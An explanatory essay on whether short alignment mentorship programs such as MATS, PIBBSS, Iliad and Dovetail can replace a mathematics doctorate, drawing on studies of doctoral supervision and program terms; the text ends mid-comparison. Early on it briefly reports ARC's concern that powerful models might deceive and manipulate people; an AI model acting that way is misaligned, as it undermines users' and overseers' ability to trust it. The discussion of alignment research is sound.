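# Can research mentorship programs replace a doctorate for mathematical AI alignment?

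## Mathematical alignment and the two ways of training for it

AI alignment is research into making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments in which they train models, probe them and measure how they behave. A smaller number work mainly with definitions, theorems and proofs, and their part of the field is called mathematical alignment. People enter it in two ways. One is a doctoral apprenticeship, which involves several years of supervised research and ends with an examined thesis. The other is a mentorship program, which pays a participant, usually called a fellow, to do research under an experienced researcher for some weeks or months. A strong mathematics graduate who wants to do this work has to decide whether a few months with a good mentor are enough or a doctorate is necessary.

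Much of the pressure to take the short route comes from forecasts of how soon very capable AI will arrive. *Announcing Iliad's New 2026 Fellowships* (2026), a call for applicants from an organization for applied mathematics in alignment, begins "Timelines are short" and concludes that the sooner people enter the field, the better. If the forecasts are right, someone who starts a doctorate this year might finish too late for the research to make a difference. That is a good reason to want a substitute for the doctorate, though it isn't evidence that one exists.

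### What is mathematical about alignment

The underlying problem, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is that machine learning systems can behave as if they had goals, and people find it difficult to understand or control what these systems are "trying" to do. ARC fears that powerful models could do harm if they tried to deceive and manipulate people, and it wants developers to be able to train helpful and honest ones instead.

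Part of the difficulty is that good behavior in training guarantees little about behavior elsewhere. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists ways for this to go wrong: a model does well on the score that its developers trained it to improve, then acts unsafely because the inputs have changed, or because an adversary has found the worst possible prompt. Testers can only try the situations they think of. A theorem covers every situation that meets its assumptions, and this is most of its appeal. (It covers none of the situations that don't, which matters later.)

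Definitions are useful in their own right. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo remarks that questions about whether an AI system has "goals" or "understanding" are vague enough for everybody to discuss, but that this vagueness also makes them intractable. MATS, a fellowship program with a theory track, bets that scaling up today's empirical methods won't settle what agency, optimization and trust are, and that mathematics and philosophy will matter a great deal once AI systems are much more capable.

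The work divides into agendas, and they have less in common than the shared label suggests.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and trust between agents are. Abram Demski's stream at MATS (a stream is the group of fellows under one mentor or team) studies when one learning process with limited reasoning should come to trust another, a typical question in the field. An answer would help people work out when they are justified in trusting an AI system.

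The learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request to hire a third researcher, Vanessa Kosoy writes that researchers could use the finished theory to analyze rigorously how unaligned agents might become a threat, and to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions.

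In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth conjectures that the structure of the world favors certain summaries of it, so very different learners, human or artificial, end up with many of the same concepts, such as "tree". If he is right, researchers might be able to find recognizable human concepts inside an AI system and refer to them when they specify what it should do.

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory well before alignment researchers took it up. It is a Bayesian theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. Those settings form a shape with corners and crossings, and Watanabe proved that its geometry governs how well such a model generalizes from data. Alignment researchers hope to use this geometry to follow how structure forms in a network during training.

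Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, describes the least information about the past needed to predict a process optimally. If a sequence alternates between 0 and 1, the last symbol is enough. Predicting other processes requires a continually updated set of probabilities over hidden conditions, called a belief state. One MATS stream builds on its mentors' finding that networks trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) represent the geometry of these belief states in their internal activity.

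ARC looks for mathematical explanations of what a trained network does. According to *Returning to ARC*, by ARC's executive director, it plans to use these explanations to detect and address misalignment. One conjecture from this research, presented in the talk *Low probability estimation*, is that anything random sampling can estimate, an algorithm that exploits the underlying structure can estimate at least as well.

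### Why the work is hard to teach

In most of mathematics, a student works with existing definitions. The supervisor suggests a question about objects that people have studied for decades, and if the student's proof has a gap, someone will eventually find it.

Alignment often lacks established mathematical objects to study. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair calls his field neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He and his colleagues use almost entirely mathematical methods to understand agents in the real world, but they don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. He compares this with computation, where people could make progress on important questions without checking against reality once they had a definition that captured what they wanted to engineer. Agent foundations has no such definition yet, so a fellow who joins has to help look for one. MATS similarly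 tells its applicants that "the right formalization is itself part of the work".

In 2025, for example, ARC imagined an estimator, *G*(*X* | *π*), which takes a quantity *X* and an argument *π* about it and returns an estimate of *X*. An explanation of a large network has to divide its limited capacity among the many things that need explaining. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes this problem, capacity allocation, as crucial and extremely hard. A later comment on the same post, from ARC's side, describes a changed setup with a family of estimators, *G*ₘ(*X* | *π*), one for each budget *m* of computation. The commenter writes that with this setup ARC no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation. A fellow who had spent a three-month program on capacity allocation in 2025 might have produced sound mathematics and would surely have learned from it, but the question may have belonged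 to a formalization that ARC was about to replace.

Experiments don't quickly catch this sort of error either, at least in agent foundations. Altair writes that he has never felt that his next step should be an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and he thinks present models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. A colleague can check his proofs, but a correct proof doesn't show whether its definitions capture anything about the AI systems that companies will eventually build, and nobody can check that in an afternoon.

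One reader replied at length to Altair that the whole approach is mistaken. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like, the critic argued, so there is little reason to trust a theory about future systems if it doesn't describe either of them. The critic added that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalizes well. Another commenter responded with examples of ideas that people reached largely by thinking, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Turing's machines. The critic replied that such ideas lasted because experimenters later tested and corrected them.

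I would not want to settle that argument on a few comments, and a prospective fellow doesn't have to.

If Altair is right, fellows must learn to judge a formalization without experiments, which takes time and someone with good judgment to learn from. They are worse off if the critic is right, because their mentors have also lacked feedback from experiments.

Longer training in mathematics alone doesn't obviously solve this. Demski rates applicants roughly by "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". He would consider an excellent mathematician with no philosophy, but expects they might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting.

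There is a little direct evidence on how long new researchers take to get started. Altair's small research group, Dovetail, ran a fellowship with four fellows for about three months. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, they spent most of that time getting up to speed, as had happened in an earlier project of his. The fellows wrote explanatory posts and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair thinks this is because useful progress in agent foundations takes longer than three months, though he adds that his own skill as a leader may be part of it. Four people under one mentor can't establish a general rule, but Altair plausibly contrasts this work with mainly empirical projects, in which a fellow can form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyze the result within three months. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics both allow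 work of that kind, so short programs should do better there than in agent foundations.

### How the programs came about

Short programs for this work go back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where much of agent foundations began. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits the 2015 program with identifying three later hires, two of them part-time. The 2016 program lasted 16 days, including three days of joint research, and its 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. By 2019 the series was in its fifth year, and *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* listed the ability to "locate a good question" among its aims. MATS started in late 2021 as a trial with one mentor, Evan Hubinger. Its name then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and "theory" meant reasoning from first principles rather than running experiments.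 *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) announced a second round with six mentors, and a commenter there compared the program's structure to doctoral programs that admit a student to one particular laboratory. That same summer PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence or PrincInt, held its first fellowship for researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy. MATS has since supported over 500 researchers, according to *Applying to MATS*, and theory is now one of its seven tracks. Programs specifically for mathematicians and physicists followed, including the six-week residency advertised in *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025). In 2026 Iliad turned that residency into two programs, a month-long taught intensive and a mentored fellowship of about three months. It offered a new fellowship cohort every month from September to December.

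### What "substitute" can mean

Three invented people might each ask whether one of these programs can substitute for a doctorate, and they would be asking different things.

Marta has a master's degree in mathematics and doesn't want to spend five more years at a university. She plans to go from one mentorship program to the next and then live on research grants, so the programs have to replace the whole doctorate. Her plan fails if they teach her to prove theorems but not to choose worthwhile ones, or if they teach her both but nobody will employ her.

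Tomas is in the second year of a doctorate in probability. His supervisor is excellent on proofs but has never read a paper on alignment. Tomas needs a summer program to provide the supervision his department can't, chiefly advice on which problems are worth his time. The program replaces some functions of a doctorate while the university supplies the rest. A program that fully succeeds for Tomas could be useless to Marta.

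Ingrid already holds a doctorate in mathematical physics. She needs the vocabulary of a new field, some contacts and a first problem, and three months may well be plenty. But the program builds on her doctorate rather than replacing it, so if she writes a fine paper the following year, Marta can learn very little from it about how the program would work for someone without a doctorate.

A list of successful alumni can easily hide these differences. The Iliad Fellowship mainly seeks people at doctoral or postdoctoral level, or with equivalent experience, whereas *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (2025) invites applicants from undergraduates upward. Some researchers also take both routes at once. Kosoy leads research at her own group, CORAL, while she is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and she describes her work in the two places as the same.

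A doctorate does several things for a mathematician, and a mentorship program might do only some of them. Four of the doctorate's functions matter most for alignment.

Mathematical depth means knowing enough mathematics to follow current research and prove something new. Programs are hard to judge on this because they select people who already have a good deal of it. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026), for example, states that Iliad will select people by estimated mathematical strength. A fellow who shows great depth afterwards may have had it before the program.

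Problem selection means deciding which question to work on and how to formalize it. A doctorate has no automatic advantage here, since a supervisor with excellent judgment about number theory may have none about AI systems. A mentor in alignment at least works on the right subject, even if the feedback available in that field is poor.

Publishing means turning a result into a paper that strangers can check and build on. Altair thinks the alignment community around the forum LessWrong puts too few of its results where academics would look for them, and that this is mostly a mistake.

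Employers and funders who can't judge a researcher's work directly can use a doctorate as a credential. MATS gives more weight to a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work than to an applicant's background, so applicants don't necessarily need a doctorate to join its theory track. Other positions are less open to people without one. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* advertises a three-month fellowship, but also two-year postdoctoral positions in mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute in Toronto.

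## What a mathematics doctorate provides

Someone with a good first degree in mathematics can usually solve hard exercises that a teacher has checked have answers. A doctorate trains people to work on problems without knowing whether an answer exists. American and British universities provide this training differently, but in both systems some mistakes become apparent within days and others take a year.

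### From courses to examination

American students often start a doctorate straight after a bachelor's degree and spend a year or two mostly on graduate courses in subjects such as algebra, analysis and topology. They learn the standard tools and many standard arguments. Graded problem sets show students within a week or so if they have misunderstood a definition.

The student next takes qualifying examinations, with a few hours to prove things without books in several areas, including some they will never work in again. The exams are meant to test whether the student can read research papers and recognize when a tool from another area would help. A student who fails normally gets another try, and one who fails again usually leaves, often with a master's degree.

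A British doctorate includes little of this. Applicants typically have a master's degree or a four-year first degree, and many departments admit them to work with a particular supervisor. Students may take some courses, but they take nothing like the American qualifying examinations. After about a year they write a report on their research and defend it before members of the department, who can tell them to stop or to settle for a lower degree. British departments therefore rely on admissions to select for much of the breadth that American departments teach and test. Mentorship programs do the same when they select people for mathematical strength.

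American students choose a supervisor after they arrive, usually through seminars and reading courses. The choice commits both people for several years, and no examination can predict whether they will work well together. A student who changes supervisors halfway often has to change research problems too.

The supervisor then suggests a first problem. Take Tomas, the invented doctoral student in probability, and suppose that he begins with a textbook fact. If *n* measurements are independent and each has variance *σ*², their average has variance *σ*²/*n*, so it settles down to the true mean as *n* grows. His supervisor asks what happens without independence. Tomas writes out the variance of the average in full:

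(1/*n*²) [ Σ Var(*X*ᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) ], where the second sum runs over all pairs *i* < *j*.

He notices that the old proof used independence only to make the second sum vanish. If the covariances shrink geometrically as measurements get further apart, so that |Cov(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ)| ≤ *c* *r*^|*i*−*j*| for some *r* below 1, the second sum grows no faster than *n*, so the variance of the average still falls like 1/*n* and the theorem still holds. But if every pair has the same positive covariance *γ*, the variance of the average never falls below *γ*, however many measurements he takes.

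This is far too easy for a thesis, and textbooks have long contained it, but real first problems often have the same structure. The supervisor picked a question that was close to a known result, likely to be answerable, and of some interest whatever the answer. Tomas learned to find the line where a proof uses an assumption, try a weaker assumption there, and look for a counterexample when the proof fails. If he had made a mistake, his supervisor would probably have found it at their next meeting.

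The supervisor gradually leaves the choice of later problems to the student. Some of the questions the student proposes turn out to be hopeless, trivial or already solved, and it can take months to discover which. This gives doctoral students practice in selecting problems, but they learn slowly because the feedback is slow. Someone with four years for research can spend eight months on a bad problem and still finish, but a three-month fellowship is too short to allow that.

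During the doctorate, the student writes papers, and referees who don't know the student check them for gaps. The thesis collects the results, ideally into one long argument, and examiners read it. In Britain, two examiners, one from another university, usually question the student in private. They can require corrections, ask the student to revise and resubmit the thesis, or recommend a lower degree. An American student defends the thesis before a committee that includes the supervisor. Few students in either country fail outright at this stage, mostly because a competent supervisor won't let a student submit a thesis that would fail.

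### How long it takes and how many finish

NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, surveys everyone who receives a research doctorate in the United States. Its *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles by sex* covers 2024, when 921 people received doctorates in mathematics, not counting applied mathematics and statistics. They took a median of 5.8 years from starting the doctoral program and 6.7 years from finishing their bachelor's degrees. From the start of the program, applied mathematicians took 5.1 years and statisticians 5.0. A British doctorate normally takes three to four years, but much of the difference is coursework that British students do beforehand.

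Those medians cover only people who finished, and many students don't. Completion figures are much older, because someone has to follow each group of students for a decade. The Council of Graduate Schools (2008), an American association of universities, followed 12,135 doctoral students in all fields and found that 23% had a doctorate after five years, 46% after seven and 57% after ten. The ten-year completion rate for mathematics and the physical sciences together was 54.7%.

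Many of the others left fairly early. According to figures from the same project in Inside Higher Ed, about 31% of students who started in mathematics and the physical sciences in 1992 or 1995 had left within four years, more than in any of the other four broad fields. For those who started in 1998, it was about 25%. If roughly 45% never finish, more than half of those who drop out do so in the first four years. Some of this attrition is intended, since courses and qualifying examinations are there to find out who shouldn't continue, but students can still spend several years in a program before they leave.

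Completion rates can vary widely between entering classes in a single department. The Rutgers Mathematics Department's *Our Ph.D. graduation rate* reports that 100 of the 153 students who entered between 1995 and 2005 had finished by October 2010, and eight were still working toward the degree. Only 84 had finished by October of their sixth year. *The PhD completion data of the Rutgers Math Ph.D. program* breaks these totals down by entry year. Of the 16 students who entered in 1999, 15 earned the degree, compared with just four of the 12 who entered in 2000. At least 15 of those who didn't finish left with a master's degree. Rates for classes this small will vary by chance alone, so an applicant shouldn't read much into one good or bad year.

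For someone like Marta, who wants to avoid the doctorate altogether, the fair comparison is therefore between a few months in a mentorship program and about six years in a doctorate she might not finish. Comparing a program's alumni with people who hold doctorates leaves out the doctoral students who gave up.

### Whether supervision adds anything

Good supervisors tend to have good students. *Mentorship, memory, and honor*, an article about the neurobiologist Rita Levi-Montalcini, cites research in mathematics and several sciences which found that people whose mentors went on to win prizes were two to four times as likely as their peers to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. But strong students look for strong supervisors, who can pick among them, so perhaps those students would have done just as well with any supervisor.

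To tell these explanations apart, one needs a change in the faculty that the students didn't choose. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the Nazi dismissal of professors. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most German professors were civil servants. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Those dismissed were 18% of the professors but accounted for 47% of the research, measured by citation-weighted publications. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. Most vacancies stayed open for years.

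Waldinger had records of 690 people who received mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He gave each professor a fixed score based on how often other researchers later cited the professor's papers from 1925 to 1932. He measured a department's quality each year as the average score of its professors, so it could change only when professors came or went. He then used the changes caused by the dismissals to estimate how faculty quality affected students. The estimate excludes Göttingen's permanent advantages because he compared each department with itself over time. It also excludes the effects of policies that hit every university in the same year.

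The effects were large. The table shows the average outcome for all 690 people and the estimated change when faculty quality rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
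| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The upheaval in the purged departments surely accounts for some of the harm to their students, but two features of the study suggest that it wasn't the only cause. Waldinger separately estimated the effect of having more students per professor. And in some departments, measured quality rose after the purge because the dismissed professors had been less cited than their colleagues. Times Higher Education also reports that, in his findings, the worst affected students were those whose supervisors had been highly cited.

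The study has limits that bear directly on mentorship programs. Waldinger's data include only people who finished, so they can't show how many gave up after losing their professors. His measure is the quality of a whole department, which covers lectures, seminars and letters of recommendation as well as supervision. Most importantly, everyone in the sample did a doctorate, so while the results are good evidence that it matters who trains a mathematician, they don't show how long the training has to be. A supporter of short programs could reasonably cite them too, since three months with an excellent mentor might be better than several years with a mediocre one.

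Another well-known study of mathematicians supports less than it first appears to. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, and focused on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They counted how many students each mathematician trained. To see what would happen if supervisors made no difference, they shuffled the links between supervisors and students a thousand times, keeping each person's graduation date and number of students fixed. They then compared the real links with the shuffled ones.

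Students of supervisors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected. Among students of supervisors who trained ten or more, those from the first third of the supervisor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Attention may explain the pattern, since somebody with one or two students has time for them, whereas a famous professor near retirement may not. Malmgren and colleagues suggest this, but they also point out that ambitious students may seek out rising mathematicians early in their careers, and that less ambitious students may come later. Shuffling the links shows that the pattern isn't chance, but not which explanation is right.

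The number of doctoral students trained is also an odd outcome for anyone interested in alignment, because a researcher with a brilliant career at a nonprofit and no doctoral students would score zero. Mathematicians who train many students do tend to publish more, and members of the National Academy of Sciences train far more students than other mathematicians do.

A much larger recent study, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), found similar results for young supervisors. It examined 250,838 pairs of advisors and students at American universities, with students who graduated between 2006 and 2019. In all five broad fields, students of early-career advisors published more. In mathematics and computing, they also had about 16% higher odds of a faculty job within five years than students of late-career advisors, but there was no clear difference between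 students with similar publication records. Late-career advisors had an advantage in contacts, as their students in mathematics and computing had 24% higher odds of later working with one of the advisor's collaborators without the advisor.

The advisors' own publication records didn't explain the gap in how much students published. Hong and colleagues think that time spent on mentoring and the advisor's example may be part of the reason, but they measured neither. Their results are also correlational, so the sorting of students among advisors could contribute to the gap.

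Economists have argued most forcefully that sorting matters, using evidence from their own students. In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder found that students of productive supervisors at three Dutch universities were more likely to finish their doctorates. They concluded that this was because productive supervisors attract and select better students, and found no sign that a supervisor's productivity had an independent effect.

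In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) studied about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities. When they compared individual students, nearly everything about an advisor seemed to help. For instance, if an advisor's earlier students had averaged one more paper in a leading journal, the new student published 0.43 more, against an average of about 1.5. They then tested whether a whole graduating class did better when its university had better advisors. If the best students all choose the same advisor, that advisor's students will look impressive regardless of the teaching, but the class average will rise only if the advisor teaches them something.

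Most of the apparent benefits became too weak or too uncertain to rely on. Average results hardly changed when an advisor with an excellent record of successful students arrived from elsewhere. The exception was the advisors' own research, as one more paper by the advisors was still associated with about 0.16 more papers by the student.

This contradicts Waldinger less than it seems to, because he also measured faculty quality by research. Both studies found a benefit from training under productive researchers that ordinary sorting within a department can't explain. Angrist and Diederichs do give a reason to discount other claims about great supervisors, especially those based on their former students' success, and the same caution applies to mentors in short programs. They also found that no combination of these advisor characteristics explained more than about 14% of the variation in how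 much students later published, so having a good advisor is far from a guarantee that a student will publish much.

Supervision by an active researcher probably helps, though less than a comparison of famous supervisors with obscure ones would suggest. The evidence doesn't establish a minimum amount of supervision, or even that the doctorate is the most important time to have a mentor. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to later success than doctoral ones. Biomedicine differs greatly from mathematics, but Ingrid, who already has her doctorate, might take some encouragement from that finding.

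### What can't be learned from papers

If a supervisor does add something to what a mathematics student can learn from papers, a common explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully put into words and so pass on by working together. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the idea famous with the remark that we know more than we can tell. For example, people who ride bicycles well usually can't explain how they keep their balance, and a written explanation wouldn't help a beginner much.

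The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics in the early 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design had been published, but no laboratory he studied got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with somebody who had already built one.

Mathematics ought to be the hardest case for this idea. A laser can fail because a wire is slightly too long and nobody thought to mention the length, but a proof is supposed to include every step. If it does, a careful reader can check it without meeting the author.

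That is true of checking a proof but much less true of finding one. In the example above, the page shows that geometrically shrinking covariances are enough. It doesn't show why the supervisor asked about independence when Tomas could have weakened some other assumption, or how many versions they tried first. It also doesn't show how the supervisor knew that the question would take a month and not five years. Mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts, so a student who only reads papers sees a skewed sample of mathematical work, in which every idea succeeds.

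Waldinger's students offer a partial test of whether print carries everything that matters for research. After 1933 they could still read the dismissed professors' published work, yet their dissertations were less likely to reach top journals. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that a decline in the quality of the local faculty did not reduce the output of the professors who remained. This difference is what one would expect if the professors had already learned what their colleagues could teach in person and the students hadn't.

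However, contacts would explain this nearly as well. Waldinger himself thinks young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it. Students who lost Richard Courant as a teacher also lost someone who could write to editors and help them find jobs.

Some evidence also counts against the simple view that tacit skill passes from one person to another mainly through shared work. If it did, students who write papers with their advisors should benefit a lot. Angrist and Diederichs found that economics students who had coauthored with their advisors by graduation published no more afterwards than others. Students whose theses cited an advisor's work did publish about 16% more, which suggests that working on a similar subject may matter more than coauthorship, although selection could also explain this.

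Mathematicians probably do have tacit knowledge, but it is mostly judgment about what to try, when to give up, and which definitions are worth keeping. Research in agent foundations requires a great deal of this judgment.

Some tacit knowledge takes only an afternoon to pass on, such as the habit of trying the smallest nontrivial case first, so a short mentorship program can teach it too. Other kinds may require watching someone make many decisions and seeing how they turn out. A student who meets a supervisor weekly for 40 weeks a year has about 160 meetings in four years, while a fellow who meets a mentor weekly has about 12 in three months. A program could close some of that gap by having the mentor and fellow work together every day, but that wouldn't shorten the time it takes to find out whether a problem was a good choice.

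### Where the doctorate falls short

These benefits depend on having an available supervisor. Elephant in the Lab's *When relationships between supervisors and doctoral researchers go wrong* describes problems with supervisors as a frequent contributor to decisions to quit, alongside family circumstances and departmental culture. Students may find it hard to complain because supervisors control so much of their working lives. Some supervisors are also too busy. Among the economists in *Dissertation Paths*, the busiest 10% of advisors accounted for about half of all advising relationships, although the study found no sign that their students published less.

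Mathematicians who want to work on alignment also have few potential thesis supervisors who know the subject. Without a count of qualified supervisors, the best evidence of how bad the shortage is comes from where the leading researchers work. Neither ARC nor Dovetail awards degrees, and Kosoy is a doctoral student herself, so she couldn't normally be anyone's official supervisor.

Her doctoral work is also her alignment work, so the obstacle isn't absolute. A student can sometimes find a professor who will supervise alignment research under the name of learning theory, probability or mathematical physics. But that professor may be able to judge only the proofs, and the examiners might pass a thesis whose definitions have nothing to do with real agents. Academic incentives can also push a student toward problems that are unrelated to real agents.

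This should be less of a problem for singular learning theory and computational mechanics, because both began as academic subjects. A statistician who works on singular models can supervise much of the research in singular learning theory without having any view on AI risk.

One remedy is to have more than one supervisor. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, traced over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighboring parts of physics and chemistry. Students with several doctoral supervisors did better than students with one, measured, as in Malmgren and colleagues, by how many doctoral students they later trained. When the supervisors came from very different intellectual backgrounds, more people trained many students, but more also trained none. Tomas would take a similar gamble by adding an alignment mentor to his supervisor in probability,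 but he would at least have one person to check his proofs and another to tell him whether the results were worth proving.

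## How the short programs are built

Marta and Tomas would be choosing from the same few programs. Most offer a mentor, some money and a fixed number of weeks. They differ more in whom they admit and in what happens after the program ends, and these differences largely determine whether a program could replace any part of a doctorate.

### Length, place and pay

The table gives the 2026 terms for the MATS theory track, the PIBBSS summer fellowship, the residency that PIBBSS held with Iliad, the two Iliad programs that followed it, and the Dovetail fellowship. PIBBSS is now called PrincInt but still runs the summer fellowship under the old name.

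| Program | Length | Place | Pay | Final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS theory track (autumn) | 10 weeks, then an extension phase for some | Berkeley or London | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | A paper, report, conceptual write-up or formal result |
| PIBBSS fellowship (summer) | 3 months | London | $4,000 a month, plus housing support | A project, presented at a symposium |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency | 6 weeks | London | $6,000 to $15,000, by seniority | A research proposal |
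| Iliad Intensive | 4 weeks (3 in August) | London or Berkeley | $5,000 in total, for travel and housing | None |
| Iliad Fellowship (September cohort) | 3 months | London | $6,000 a month, for travel and housing | Research outputs or a proposal |
| Dovetail fellowship | 10 weeks | Remote, UK residents only | £30 an hour | A write-up |

The main MATS program lasts ten weeks, which is short for theory. MATS wants something concrete by the end but expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results afterwards. Some can do this in an extension phase that begins in December, if MATS accepts them. During the main program, each fellow also has $8,000 a month for computing, though those who work on proofs may use little of it. *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026), a MATS notice on a mailing list for discrete mathematicians, also lists office space and help with immigration.

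The PIBBSS fellowship takes people from many fields, but mathematicians can find mentors for their kind of work. Its mentors have included Abram Demski and John Wentworth. The fellowship ran only in the summer until this year, but PIBBSS (2026) has announced a winter cohort of about 20 fellows in Cape Town from November to February. Fellows will receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight.

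The residency ran for six weeks, from January 5 to February 13. Residents worked with a mentor to develop a research plan and were not expected to produce a result. Iliad then offered to help them apply to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support, since the residency was meant to begin a longer project.

Students in the Iliad Intensive attend lectures and do exercises but have no research project of their own. They work from ten to six, five days a week, for four weeks. They spend about 6.5 hours of each day learning, or roughly 130 hours in total. Iliad's fellows do mentored research instead, though those in the September cohort may drop in on the Intensive's lectures. In the later cohorts that Iliad (2026) announced, the fellowship lasts 11 or 14 weeks, and fellows can choose between London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

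The required output of an Iliad fellowship is less clear. When Iliad announced the fellowship, it said three months would give fellows time for "substantial research outputs". *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026), a listing on a scholarship site, describes the end product as a research proposal. Much of the listing matches the old residency call nearly word for word, so the proposal may be left over from that call. Applicants would do well to ask Iliad which it expects, because a fellow who writes only a proposal practices planning research but not carrying it out, as a fellow who proves a theorem does.

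Dovetail pays the equivalent of £62,400 a year for full-time work, or £12,000 for ten weeks. Fellows can also work half-time for half the pay. The money comes from a grant by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and the residence rule is a condition of that grant. In *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, the group offered £36,000 a year but described the ten weeks as an extended work trial, after which some fellows would stay for a full year. The 2026 call offers only a possible extension, if there is money for one.

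### Who gets in

PIBBSS has the most senior fellows of these programs. Its 2024 fellows typically had at least a doctorate, and one, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The organizers thought the 2024 fellows were more senior than those in 2023, and that this was why their research was more sophisticated and complete. Their explanation implies that much of the quality came from experience the fellows already had.

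PIBBSS is officially open to anyone with research experience comparable to that of a doctoral student or postdoc. Applicants send a CV, a personal statement and, optionally, work samples, then develop a project and find a mentor during interviews. Individual mentors can require more. Vanessa Kosoy, a mentor in the summer 2026 fellowship, required no credentials but did require experience proving original, nontrivial theorems. Few people have that experience without having started a doctorate.

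The Iliad Fellowship has much the same policy. When a reader asked why it was only for doctoral students, Iliad replied that it wanted "the sort of people who would have or be doing" a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but didn't require the degree.

The Intensive is far easier to enter. Iliad had 40 applicants for the April 2026 course and a final cohort of 16. One prospective applicant had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis independently. An organizer replied that this would probably have been enough in April, though the requirements might become stricter. Students who do very well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship, even without a doctorate. But a month of lectures is unlikely to prepare many people who start with undergraduate analysis to work among doctoral researchers.

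MATS admits more people who are early in their careers. In its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63, 10% held a doctorate, about 18% were working toward one, and 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. These figures are nearly three years old, though, and they cover every stream, while most of the cohort did experimental work. The theory track may well attract people with more mathematical training.

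MATS is also harder to get into than those percentages might suggest. It accepted 15% of 429 applicants that winter. In 2026, applicants fill in a general form, which takes an hour or two, and choose one or more tracks. They then apply to particular streams and complete an evaluation for the track. Those who pass a central review may face further tests from individual mentors before a final interview. The theory track looks for people with backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and similar subjects, ideally with written work that shows their ability. A doctoral student will usually have something suitable to send, while Marta may have only her master's thesis.

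Dovetail takes the widest range of people, from undergraduates to postdocs. According to a bulletin to students from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026), the group wanted strong mathematical research ability and did not require experience in AI safety. Early fellows included an undergraduate at Harvard and a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Still, the group expects everyone to be ready for graduate-level mathematical research, and its leaders say the undergraduates they have met at that level had all gone well beyond their degree courses.

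Dovetail's selection process includes a small piece of the work itself. After two interviews, Dovetail pays applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal. Altair accepted three of the 14 applicants for the first fellowship, and a fourth fellow joined from his earlier project. He turned some people down because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

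### Hours with a mentor

Supervision at MATS varies by stream. By default, Demski meets each fellow alone for one hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators may join. Fellows at ARC meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. In a stream on how multiple agents model, threaten or merge with each other, the mentor comes in about two days a week and is free for discussion then.

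Other arrangements give a fellow less time alone with a mentor. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes a stream on singular learning theory in which the two mentors planned to meet the whole team every week and each fellow individually every other week, which would be five times in a ten-week program. They also offered help with obstacles between meetings and expected team members to arrange calls with each other.

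Dovetail holds a total of two to five individual and group meetings a week because its leaders find that the research problems take a long time to explain. PIBBSS and the residency promise a mentor in their calls for applications but don't specify the number of hours.

For a rough comparison with a doctorate, suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week, the doctorate takes five years of 40 working weeks each, and the student sees the supervisor for an hour each week. Suppose also that the MATS extension lasts six months, or 26 weeks, and that the mentor keeps the same weekly hours throughout.

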